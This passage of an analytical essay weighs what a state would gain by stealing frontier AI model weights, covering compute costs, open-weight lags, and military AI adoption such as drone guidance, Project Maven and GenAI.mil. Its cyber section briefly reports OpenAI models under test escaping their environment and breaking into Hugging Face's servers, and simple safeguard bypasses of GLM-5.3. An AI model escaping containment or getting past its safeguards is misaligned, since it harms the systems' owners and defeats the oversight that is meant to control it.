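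Seven years later, the engine is still the Gillis' best evidence. The upgraded J-20A is supposed to receive the more powerful WS-15, but *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut* (Newdick, 2026) reports that the J-20As that rehearsed for the Zhuhai airshow on December 4, 2026 still had older WS-10 series engines. Newdick notes that the WS-15 may still have problems, or that the air force may consider the latest WS-10 good enough. China has at least stopped depending on Russian engines for the aircraft. *China's state media gives key details on China's upgraded J-20A* (Li, 2026) quotes a commentator on Chinese state television who says the domestic engines allow sustained supersonic flight, an ability that Newdick associates with the WS-15.

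In other respects China has done better than a reader of the 2019 article would have expected. Western sources counted about 50 J-20s at the end of 2019. The analyst Andreas Rupprecht, cited in Newdick (2026), *How Many J-20 Mighty Dragon Fighters Does China Actually Have?*, estimates that China had probably received around 500 by mid-2026. Bronk (2026), *The evolution of Russian and Chinese air power threats*, published by the British think tank RUSI, put the number in service at about 300 in late 2025 and production at about 120 a year. The two estimates are compatible only if many finished aircraft were awaiting delivery or production has since risen. By either estimate, China has far more J-20s than the US Air Force's 185 F-22s. Bronk expects China to have about 1,000 J-20s by 2030 and concludes that Chinese air power posed a fundamentally different level of threat in 2025 than in 2020.

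The Gillis had also argued that China was struggling to catch up even with Russia in older types of fighter. But by 2020, RUSI saw China building a clear technical lead over Russia in most aspects of combat aircraft, according to FlightGlobal.

None of this refutes their central claim. They claimed only that China could not catch up in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost, and China has spent decades and a great deal of money. But they measured success by whether the J-20 matched the F-22. A fighter that is somewhat worse but several times as numerous can still change the balance in the western Pacific, much as a navy can be useful without an American supercarrier. The number of J-20s also reflects China's manufacturing capacity more than its hacking. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) credits the absorption of foreign technology with most of the PLA's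 current capabilities, and a state can absorb only what its own industry can make.

Another recent assessment supports Horowitz more than the Gillis. Major Derek Ecklebe, of the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, argues that China has copied the hardware of stealth but paid too little attention to the tactics and planning that make it effective, according to Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026). Ecklebe relies on published Chinese writings, which may not show what pilots practice. He also warns that Chinese air defenses are formidable because they combine radars, passive detectors and satellites in shared command centers, which shows that China is not neglecting integration everywhere.

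Four cases cannot establish a rule, particularly when three of them come from one country. They are well known because they ended in a visible bomb, aircraft or computer. A theft that led nowhere, or that only improved an existing weapon, would probably have stayed secret. The Gillis compare only two cases, a century apart, and they knew how both had turned out when they chose them.

### A design and a working product

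Fuchs gave the Soviets a description of a bomb, and the hackers who entered the Pentagon's servers took descriptions of aircraft. In both cases, the country that received the descriptions still had to build the weapon. The three B-29s were finished aircraft that could fly, but to get a fourth the Soviets had to build it. Most of the Gillis' argument concerns this manufacturing step, where a country can be held back by a lack of machine tools and unwritten know-how.

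Copied weights are a finished product, as Aschenbrenner argued. The developer needed tacit knowledge to make them, just as a turbine maker needs skill to build an engine, but that work is complete by the time they are stolen. The need for tacit knowledge, which the Gillis emphasize, therefore does little to stop a state from possessing a working model, though it would matter again if the state tried to train a successor.

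The System/360 is the closest of the older cases to a stolen AI model, because the Soviets could run IBM's programs much as IBM had written them. The programs arrived finished, and the problems came from the machines around them. An armed force with a stolen model could be in a similar position. To direct a group of fighters and drones, the model would need data from radars that can pick out a stealth aircraft, sent over radio links that work under jamming, and the aircraft would need reliable engines. These are the kinds of products the Gillis wrote about, and the stolen file contains none of them. The Gillis expected that fitting AI into weapons would take heavy investment and long trial and error, because it adds another complicated component to systems that already have too many. This objection hardly applies to a hacking unit or an office of translators, which needs little beyond computers.

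A capable model might also help the thief build what it lacks. The Gillis wrote in 2019 that AI could complement human creativity and intuition in weapons design but not replace them, and AI agents can now do far more engineering work than they could then. The effect should be largest in software, which the Gillis blame for most delays in advanced weapons. A better jet engine also requires people to cast turbine blades, run them until they fail and find out why, so a stolen model could shorten China's long effort on the WS-15 engine only to the extent that analysis, rather than testing, is delaying it.

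## What a stolen model costs to run and how long its advantage lasts

An armed force that steals an AI model still needs computers to run it, just as the Soviet engineers who copied IBM's software did. In 2018 Horowitz wrote that running a trained algorithm takes far less computing power than training it. On that basis alone, a stolen model would have low financial intensity, meaning it would be cheap to adopt.

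The statement is still true of a single answer. A model that summarizes a report writes perhaps a thousand tokens and stops. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) counts an agent as one continuously running session of a model like those behind today's coding tools. At 50 tokens a second, such a session would write 4.3 million tokens a day, about as many as 4,300 such summaries. The hardware bill therefore depends on how many agents the thief wants to run, and stealing the model does not reduce that bill.

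### Chips for a hundred thousand agents

Suppose, for illustration, that the stolen model has 2 trillion parameters (weights) and that each takes up one byte. The model then fills 2 terabytes of memory. NVIDIA's H200, an AI chip released in 2024, has 141 gigabytes, so the thief needs at least 15 of them to load one copy. Running it takes more, because each agent also uses memory for the text it is working on. Three standard servers with eight chips each would leave about 1.4 terabytes for that.

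Suppose this 24-chip copy produces 10,000 tokens a second in total. If each agent uses 50 tokens a second, the copy can serve 200 agents. A hundred thousand agents would need 500 copies, or 12,000 chips.

The assumed size is reasonable, if a little low. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety in Silicon Valley*). Storing them at one byte each would take at least 20 H200s. Engineers can compress each parameter to half a byte, usually with some loss of quality, and 10 chips would then be enough.

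The assumed speed is much less certain. The chip maker NVIDIA has published results from a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that replays recorded coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve at once. The sessions include pauses while the agent uses a tool, and the average request contains about 27,000 tokens. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, running at about 30 tokens a second, an H200 served 1.4 agents. A GB300, a newer chip that NVIDIA connects in groups of 72, served 57.5. NVIDIA wants to sell the newer chips and may have presented them favorably, but the difference would be very large even if the results overstate it considerably.

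A stolen frontier model would probably take more hardware to run than DeepSeek V4 Pro. Li and Bye estimate that the AI hardware produced from 2025 through 2027 could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek's model. With the most capable models, they expect the same hardware to supply the working hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. An agent running around the clock works about as many hours as four employees, so this equals 33 million to 167 million agents. Each would need roughly 11 to 57 times as much hardware as an agent running DeepSeek's model. This inference is rough because American companies don't publish the size of their best models.

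| Case | Agents per chip | Chips for 100,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration above | 8.3 | 12,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on H200 | 1.4 | about 71,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on GB300 | 57.5 | about 1,700 |
| Leading closed model on GB300, inferred from Li and Bye | about 1 to 5 | 20,000 to 100,000 |

So 12,000 chips is probably too few for a frontier model, and far too few if the thief has only older chips. The type of chip affects this estimate more than any other factor, and it also affects how much power is needed. By NVIDIA's figures, 100,000 agents running DeepSeek's model would draw about 1.6 megawatts on GB300s and 38 megawatts on H200s.

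At an assumed round figure of $40,000 for a chip and its share of the server, the 24-chip copy costs about $1 million and the 12,000 chips about $480 million. The larger sum would buy four or five J-20 fighters at the prices the Gillis cite. A stolen model is therefore cheap to run for a hacking unit that wants a few dozen agents. An army that wants an agent for every staff officer could spend several billion dollars, which a major power can still afford.

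By Horowitz's reasoning, AI chips should be easier to acquire because companies sell them commercially, but a commercial market lowers the cost of adoption only for states that are allowed to buy from it. The United States restricts sales of the best chips to China, so the Chinese military can't simply buy the ones an American bank can.

### China's computing stock and its other users

China has many AI chips, but far fewer powerful ones than the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China and 72 percent in the United States. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news article about the same research, reports that China has about 18 percent of the chips by number. Its share of computing power is smaller because it relies more on weaker chips, partly because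 of export controls. Epoch AI based its estimates mainly on customs records and the fact that Taiwanese factories package nearly all advanced AI chips. This method could easily miss smuggled chips, and perhaps some that China makes itself.

Other estimates of the American advantage are similar. Parrack (2026) puts it at about nine to one in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, and Dan Wang puts it at roughly seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

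If China got a tenth of the global hardware stock that Li and Bye project, it could run between 3 million and 17 million agents on the most capable models. It will probably get less, since export controls keep most of the newest chips out, but 100,000 agents would still take up only a few percent of the total. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 Huawei chips at a single site in Inner Mongolia (Hart 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). The 12,000 chips in the illustration are 7.5 percent of that number, although a Huawei chip and an H200 may serve very different numbers of agents.

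Smuggling could also meet a requirement of this size. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* treats the difference as a likely sign of smuggling. At $40,000 per chip, $3 billion would buy 75,000 chips.

China could therefore find the chips for a stolen model, but it would have to take them from other users. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that worldwide demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Chinese AI companies are especially short of computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.AI) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). AI companies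 use most of their computing for experiments. If the Chinese government took chips from its AI companies to run a stolen American model, it would slow the development of the Chinese models meant to replace the stolen one.

Even after the theft, the owner can run more copies of the model than the thief. Parrack argues that as AI improves, extra computing power increasingly works like extra manpower, because it runs more AI workers in the economy and, if necessary, in the military. If both sides had the same model, the United States could run at least seven times as many agents. Jason Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year while its raw computing power grew 2.6 times, because newer hardware is better at running agents than its raw speed suggests. Most of that hardware is in America, so the real ratio may be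 higher than seven.

How much the number of agents matters depends on the job. Mass surveillance or a big research program benefits from every additional agent. A hacking team trying to get into one particular network only needs enough agents to find a way in, so it matters little that the Americans have more.

### The gap between stolen and published models

A thief gains only what the stolen model can do beyond the models the thief already has. For China, those include every open-weight model and any models Chinese companies keep private.

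Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days the best open-weight model lagged behind publicly available closed models. He took its score on an index compiled by Artificial Analysis and looked up when a closed model had first reached that score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, now scored 368. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4. It grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, then drops. Several earlier open-weight flagship models were two to six months behind when they came out, and Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own general index.

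The gap is larger in hacking ability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a comparison by Barry that Epoch AI published in October 2026, found that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested slightly older models a few months before Epoch AI's comparison, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two organizations used different tests, so the figures don't show that the gap has widened again.

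Public benchmarks may make open-weight models look better than they are, since developers can tune a model to a test they have seen. *How far behind are open models?*, a post-January 2025 analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. If the same bias persists, the actual lag is probably longer than the three months Raschka calculated.

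The gap is also smaller for China than the published models suggest. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) before releasing the weights. Moonshot probably still has the earlier version, and the Chinese military could ask for it, which would be easier than breaking into Anthropic.

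American companies have unpublished models as well. Raschka notes that the laboratories may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models. If a company finished a model six months before releasing it, a thief who took it on the day it was finished would have a lead of perhaps nine months in general ability and a year in hacking. Nobody outside the companies knows how long this delay usually is, but it is the main reason to treat three months in general ability and six to seven months in hacking as low estimates for a well-timed theft.

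### How slow absorption uses up the lead

The stolen model begins to lose its lead on the day of the theft, and the armed force begins to learn how to use it on the same day at the earliest. A very simple formula, offered here only as an illustration, combines the two:

gain = share absorbed × remaining lead

Suppose the stolen model's lead shrinks evenly to zero over *L* months as the rival's own models catch up, while the share of the force that uses the stolen model well grows evenly to 100 percent over *A* months. Until month *A*, the gain in month *t* is (*t*/*A*) × (1 − *t*/*L*).

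Suppose a stolen model is 6 months ahead of domestic ones and an army needs 24 months to absorb it fully. After three months, the army has absorbed one-eighth of what it could, and half the lead remains. Its gain peaks then, at one-sixteenth, or about 6 percent, of what it would get from the full lead with full absorption. By the sixth month, the army is using the model in a quarter of the places where it could help, but the model is no better than a domestic one. A hacking unit that absorbs the same model in one month still has five-sixths of the lead left, so its gain peaks at about 83 percent. Over the whole six months, the unit gains about ten times as much as the army, relative to what each could have gained.

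| | Lead of 3 months | Lead of 6 months | Lead of 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Absorption in 24 months** | 3% | 6% | 13% |
| **Absorption in 6 months** | 13% | 25% | 50% |
| **Absorption in 1 month** | 67% | 83% | 92% |

Each figure is the highest gain as a share of the initial lead. The 24-month absorption time is an assumption, and real times vary widely by use.

A longer lead helps the slow army more than the table suggests, because the gap in ability is also larger. If progress is steady, a 12-month lead represents twice as much ability as a 6-month lead, and the slow army gets to use twice the share of it, so its peak advantage is four times as large. An unreleased model might therefore be worth stealing even for an army that would waste most of the value of a model already on sale.

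The gain is larger if the army already uses a domestic model and can replace it with the stolen one. Suppose a quarter of the force has working AI systems and engineers need a month to make the swap. The gain in that quarter peaks at 83 percent, or about 21 percent across the whole force, which is more than three times what the army would gain by starting from nothing. The other three-quarters of the force would still have to go through the slow adoption process.

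An army that can swap models quickly benefits even without theft. It can install the next Kimi or DeepSeek model just as fast as a stolen one, which is partly why the stolen model's lead disappears.

The formula is least reliable where a short period of use has lasting effects. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could attack recent versions of the Firefox browser by itself for about $1,000 of computing. It used flaws that Firefox's developers had already fixed, but the fixes had not yet reached users. An attacker has only a short time before users receive such fixes, but keeps any files and passwords copied in that time. If a stolen model gets a hacking unit into a ministry's network in the second week of use, the unit may still be reading the ministry's mail when the model is obsolete. In that case, a formula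 that puts the gain at zero after six months would be badly wrong.

Using a stolen model for AI research also has lasting effects. Epoch AI judges that training on a stronger model's answers probably doesn't make up for having a tenth of a competitor's computing power, but may shrink the disadvantage severalfold. It mentions one limit, among others, that companies can keep their best models to themselves. A thief that steals an unreleased model avoids this limit and can generate as much training data as its chips allow, without false accounts. The thief's own models would keep the improvement after the stolen one had lost its lead.

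Repeated theft would undermine the calculation more. If spies brought back a new model every three months, the lead would fall to half between thefts and return to full with each one. After 24 months, even the slow army would have finished absorbing the technology, and if it could install each new model quickly, it would always get between 50 and 100 percent of the lead. The victim would then have been wrong to take comfort from the slow army's first six months. But every theft risks detection, and an army that needs long safety tests for each model might still be testing the old one when the next arrives.

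The formula also treats half-finished absorption as half the benefit. That seems about right for translation, because each office benefits from a better translator whether or not other offices have one. A command system that connects only half the units may be worth much less than half, and running new and old procedures side by side could make things worse for a while. The share absorbed also can't exceed what the available chips can serve, so an army with trained staff but no spare computing also couldn't put the model to use.

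After the stolen model's lead is gone, the army keeps whatever reorganization it has carried out. A force that spends two years learning to work with AI agents will be much better at using its own country's models. It could have started that learning with a published model instead of a stolen one.

### A thief without an AI industry

A poorer state that could copy a model, but has no company able to train a similar one, could afford to run the stolen model on a small scale. The 24 chips in the illustration fit in three servers and are much easier to smuggle than 12,000. If the benchmark on H200s is a better guide, those 24 chips would serve about 34 agents running a model like DeepSeek's, rather than the illustration's 200, and probably fewer running a frontier model. A hacking unit could still do a lot with that many agents. Most such states could not run a hundred thousand, because of the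 export controls and the electricity required as much as the price.

But the poorer state could rent or download a model instead of stealing one. According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), Moonshot charges $10 per million output tokens and $2 per million input tokens. An agent writing 50 tokens a second all day would cost about $43 a day, or $16,000 a year, and two hundred such agents would cost a little over $3 million a year, before input charges. Renting requires no chips and few engineers, but Moonshot could see the requests and cut off the customer. The state can avoid both risks by downloading the weights and running them on the same kind of hardware that a stolen model would need.

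The published models weaken the argument that theft is worth most to a state that could never have built a model. Without stealing anything, such a state could download a model about three months behind the public frontier, or six to seven months behind in hacking. It wouldn't need to steal one to avoid safeguards either. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by Anthropic, reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, which developed GLM-5.3, but anyone can download the model and check the result.

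Falling prices help the poorer state in a similar way. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did. Some of the drop comes from better chips, which would also make a stolen model cheaper to run. Much of it comes from newer, smaller models that can do what a large one did a year before. A state with only a few dozen chips might soon get more work out of a small published model than out of a huge stolen one.

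All of this depends on companies in other countries continuing to publish their weights. Epoch AI points out that Alibaba has shown signs of moving toward closed models and that Meta has gone back and forth. If publication stopped, China would still get better models every few months from its own companies, so a stolen model would keep losing its lead there. The poorer state would be left with the last model it had downloaded, so a stolen frontier model could keep its lead there for years, long enough for even a slow army to learn to use it.

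## How much reorganization military uses of AI require

A hacking unit that puts a stolen model to use within a month benefits from most of the model's lead, while an army that needs two years benefits from very little of it. The best evidence on how long each use realistically takes comes from organizations that got their AI legally. The Pentagon and large American companies can buy frontier models from the firms that make them, so when they are slow to use one, lack of access can't be the reason.

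A paying customer is an imperfect stand-in for a thief, because the customer gets the developer's software, updates and engineers, none of which come with stolen weights. But a customer also has to accept the developer's terms, which a thief can ignore. In early 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute about the terms of use for its technology, and Anthropic sued, as DefenseScoop reported.

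### Guidance software for drones

In the interview with Schneider, Joshi divided military AI into three kinds. Insight means finding things in intelligence data, autonomy means machines that move or attack without close human control, and decision support means helping commanders coordinate a battle. He expected decision support to have the most far-reaching effects, but his clearest numbers were about autonomy.

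The pilot of a small Ukrainian attack drone steers it by radio, watching video from its camera. Russian jamming often cuts the signal near the target. Guidance software recognizes the target in the video and finishes the attack without the pilot. At first, the software took over for the last few hundred meters. By early 2025, some versions took over from two kilometers away, beyond the range of any likely jammer near the target.

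Joshi reported that average pilots hit their targets 15 to 20 percent of the time without guidance and more than 80 percent of the time with it, so a unit with guidance needs one or two drones for each hit instead of five to seven. Highly trained elite pilots, he reported, hit 70 to 75 percent of the time, so half an hour of training on the guided system apparently makes a beginner slightly better than an expert. Joshi thought this could greatly reduce the time European armies with few reserves need to replace casualties.

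Joshi got these figures from drone operators and from companies that sell the guidance systems and so have a reason to exaggerate. Nobody compared guided and unguided drones against the same targets under the same jamming. But the difference would matter even if the companies had doubled their results, because at a 40 percent hit rate a unit would still need no more than half as many drones as before.

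The guidance software required little further reorganization because Ukraine had already done most of it. Ukrainian units had spent two years learning to supply and repair small drones and find targets for them, and in 2024 Ukraine made its drone forces a separate branch of the military. The software improved one step in a job that thousands of people already did. An army without drone crews would gain much less from the same software.

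Stealing a frontier model would also help only indirectly with this use. A model that fills the memory of more than a dozen data-center chips cannot run on a cheap drone, which carries a much smaller program for recognizing vehicles. The thief's engineers could use the stolen model to write and test such a program, but Ukrainian companies developed theirs without a stolen model.

More ambitious versions would require larger changes. Horowitz suggested in the same interview that one person might eventually oversee about 50 weapons, each steering itself over the last two kilometers. He thought armies might not want these weapons to communicate with each other, because an enemy could jam or hack the signals. Without that communication, the software would be simpler than a true swarm's. But an air force would still have to shift its money to cheap weapons, which Horowitz had expected its pilots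 to resist.

### Breaking into networks

Cyber operations may require even less change. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models in the title compromised the network without human help in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A model had first completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network only in April.

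The attacks were cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). But the conditions favored the models. The network was small and had automated protection, but no human defenders, real users or cloud services. Some of the usual defenses were off for technical reasons, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, although a thief could do that too.

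The test shows that the technical part of an intrusion can now happen with almost no organization behind it, but not that a model could get into a well-guarded ministry by itself. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a skilled human attacker, which is what a military hacking unit would want to know.

An incident in July 2026 showed the same thing outside a simulation. *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026) recounts how OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped the test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an American company. No spy agency had planned the operation or trained anyone for it.

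Hugging Face's response is even more relevant to a stolen model. Its security team first tried commercial AI services, but the services' safeguards blocked the investigation because it involved attack code. The team then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own hardware and reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. The team said this took hours instead of the usual days. A hacking unit with a stolen model would do much the same thing, with a few specialists running a private copy to speed up work they already know. If a company can do this during an emergency, a month seems a reasonable estimate for such a unit, which may need even less time.

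Larger institutions are slower. Ondrejka, whose company sells planning software to military commands and would gain from looser rules, complains that American defenders have to go through authorization, procurement, compliance and audits before they can use the best tools. Ondrejka also points out that nobody measures how long an authorized defender waits for access. Measuring that wait would show how much of a military's delay comes from its own rules.

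Intelligence services already have people who choose targets, read stolen documents and pass on what they learn, so a better intrusion tool fits into their existing work. An attack on a power grid to support an invasion involves many more people, and AISI's test provides no evidence about whether they could coordinate it.

### Project Maven, from drone video to the war on Iran

Project Maven provides the longest record of a military adopting AI. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz treated its drone-video software as a sustaining use, but Maven has since become more like the battle management software he expected to be hard to adopt.

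The current version, the Maven Smart System, comes from the American software company Palantir. It combines satellite pictures, drone video and other data on one map, tracks possible targets and recommends available weapons. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it replaces eight or nine separate systems that commanders used to check every day. The dates below come mainly from DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). Combatant commands are the 11 headquarters that direct American forces in a region or for a particular function.

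| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2017 | The Pentagon launches the project, and by December units in the Middle East are trying the software on drone video |
| About 2022 | Responsibility starts to split among three Pentagon offices and agencies |
| May 2024 | Palantir gets a five-year contract worth up to $480 million, at first for five combatant commands |
| May 2025 | The Pentagon raises the contract's limit to nearly $1.3 billion |
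| March 2026 | A Pentagon memo orders the system's conversion into a permanent program by the end of September |

By March 2026 every combatant command was using Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). So the first trials took less than a year, developing a system that many headquarters wanted took about seven years, and expanding it from five commands to all 11 took less than two. The last figure is the most relevant to anyone who steals a finished product, and it is close to the 24 months assumed earlier for a slow army.

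An armed force can also use a system in war before it has finished reorganizing to manage it. The war on Iran began on February 28, 2026. Nine days later, when American forces were already using Maven to bomb Iran, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed the memo making Maven a "program of record", the Pentagon's term for a program with formal status and more stable funding. He also ordered the transfer of its management from the agency that analyzes satellite images to Stanley's office, and of its contracts to an Army agreement. DefenseScoop (2026), an earlier report on the memo, quotes Feinberg as saying that the change would allow "deliberate, sustained development and enterprise-wide integration".

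That counts against a strict reading of Horowitz, on which an organization has to change before a demanding technology is useful. But American commands had the most important part of the organization long before Maven, including targeting staffs, lawyers, weapons planners and a chain of approval, and the software made their existing procedure faster. Emelia Probasco, a former naval officer at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks Maven is growing because people like it. Officers are more likely to like a system that saves them work without taking away their authority.

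Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven existed. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that Stanley later gave a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days. That averages about 340 a day, about a third of the first day's rate.

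It is unclear how much of this the AI contributed. The first day of a planned war depends on lists that staffs prepared in advance and on having enough aircraft and missiles in range. Maven also includes a lot of ordinary software for combining data. Anthropic's Claude was part of the system during the war, but no published comparison shows what the commands would have achieved using Maven without Claude. A rival that stole Claude would still lack the map, the data connections and the trained staffs.

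Officials have described the AI's role in different ways. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. But Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in June that specialists still develop the target lists "independent of AI", and that AI helps decide when to strike by accounting for the weather and the position of friendly forces. Both accounts could be true if people compiled the lists and the software then ranked the targets and matched them with weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, said that AI could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days, but that people would always make the final decision to shoot.

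Breaking Defense also reported that Pentagon users used 20 billion tokens a day. At the 4.3 million tokens a day assumed earlier for one agent, this equals the output of fewer than 5,000 agents. The true number is probably much lower, because such totals usually include the text that models read. A military with the best models and plenty of money, fighting a major air war, was therefore using a small fraction of what a hundred thousand agents could produce. This suggests that in 2026 the number of useful jobs it had found for its models limited its use of AI at least as much as the number of chips did.

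### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports an estimate of 120 children killed, while Klare puts the death toll at more than 170, most of them students. A preliminary Pentagon investigation found that the United States was responsible. President Trump said in June that he had not read the Pentagon's report and did not think American forces had carried out the strike, according to the Associated Press (2026).

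Most accounts agree that the targeting data were out of date, but they differ on why the error was not corrected. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the mistake was probably a common human error. The Washington Post (2026) also reported a probable intelligence error on the target list. According to the Los Angeles Times, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years before the strike, but others missed the analyst's note, and the military's computer systems did not share information.

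Two other accounts put more blame on how the military used the information it had. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three sources who told CNN that repeated warnings to recheck the old intelligence were ignored. heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* describes media reports that Maven copied a wrong classification from a database and passed it on without verification. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so outsiders cannot tell how far the software contributed. Palantir's denial is partly compatible with the heise account, because a program can work as designed and still spread a false entry faster.

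The strike shows why the number of targets per day is a poor measure of effectiveness. Suppose one in 500 entries on a target list is wrong. A force that strikes 100 targets a day will hit a wrong one about every five days, but a force that strikes 1,000 will hit about two a day. If the same number of people check the longer list, they will have a tenth as much time for each entry and will probably miss more mistakes. To keep the number of wrong strikes constant, the force would have to improve its checking enough to cut the error rate to one in 5,000.

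A target list without errors could still be ineffective. Destroying 1,000 targets matters only if the enemy needed them and can't easily replace them, and if their loss advances the war's aims. Counting destroyed targets measures activity, as the US Army's body counts did in Vietnam. Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument about data and judgment fits the Minab case well. The Americans had a very fast system but nobody with the time and authority to find out what the building was.

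A rival willing to accept more civilian deaths might want to put less effort into checking its data. But stale data would still cause it to waste missiles on empty buildings and leave real bases standing, and its entries would go out of date sooner against an opponent that moves its forces often.

### An assistant for three million people

Office work requires the least skill of any military use of AI but involves the most people. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that gave its staff a version of Google's Gemini. Michael said the department had 80,000 AI users that month and 1.5 million by June, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported 1.7 million users in a workforce of about 3 million around the start of September, when the Pentagon added military versions of ChatGPT and Grok.

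Michael attributes the growth to people already knowing from their private lives what chatbots could do. At work, nobody had been sure which tools they could use or what the rules were. The department's leaders removed that uncertainty, and more than a million people signed on within six months. Old bureaucracies can evidently adopt a tool quickly when their leaders want it and it doesn't change anyone's job.

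The figures are much weaker evidence of how deeply the tool has changed their work. Michael said that a million and a half people were using AI every day. Later that month, the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, made a weaker claim, that more than 1.6 million people "have used" the site. That count would include someone who tried it once in January and never returned. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reports 1.3 million users and 57 million prompts by May, or about 44 prompts per user since the launch. Many of those users had joined recently, but the average is still low for a tool in daily use.

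The counts of agents have the same problem. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that staff had made 100,000 agents on the site by April. In June, the department said there were hundreds of thousands. Making one can be as simple as saving instructions for a particular task, and the totals don't show how many people use the agents. About 50,000 people, or roughly one for every 30 users, had signed up for training by June, and there was a waiting list.

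The figures also don't show any gain in fighting ability. Michael said he was talking about "the average employee" and not about troops in Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the Middle East. His examples were writing job descriptions and drafting an annual report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. Savings like these free people for other work, but that work may just be more reports, so a force gains militarily only if its leaders give those people something more useful to do.

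At this rate, a thief could spread a stolen model through its offices in about six months, if it already had a suitable network and were willing to let that many people know about the model. Secret work is harder because, according to Michael, the Pentagon can't run it on ordinary commercial clouds and needs separate data centers with no outside connections. The Pentagon requested close to $30 billion for fiscal year 2027 for new AI supercomputers and the infrastructure to power them. A rival hiding a stolen model would need the same kind of closed system from the first day.

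### A command for autonomous weapons

None of these cases required the American military to change who commands its forces or what it buys. It now has to consider both because of drones. The Pentagon aims to have a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which would unite its drone efforts, operating by October 1, 2027, according to an internal memo of November 30, 2026 described in DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

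Ten months is fast for a new headquarters, but opening one only begins a reorganization. If a rival stole a model with a 12-month lead and took the same ten months to set up a command for it, only two months of the lead would remain when the command opened. Its officers would still have to write doctrine, train crews and hold exercises. Even the 24 months assumed earlier for a slow army looks too short for uses on this scale.

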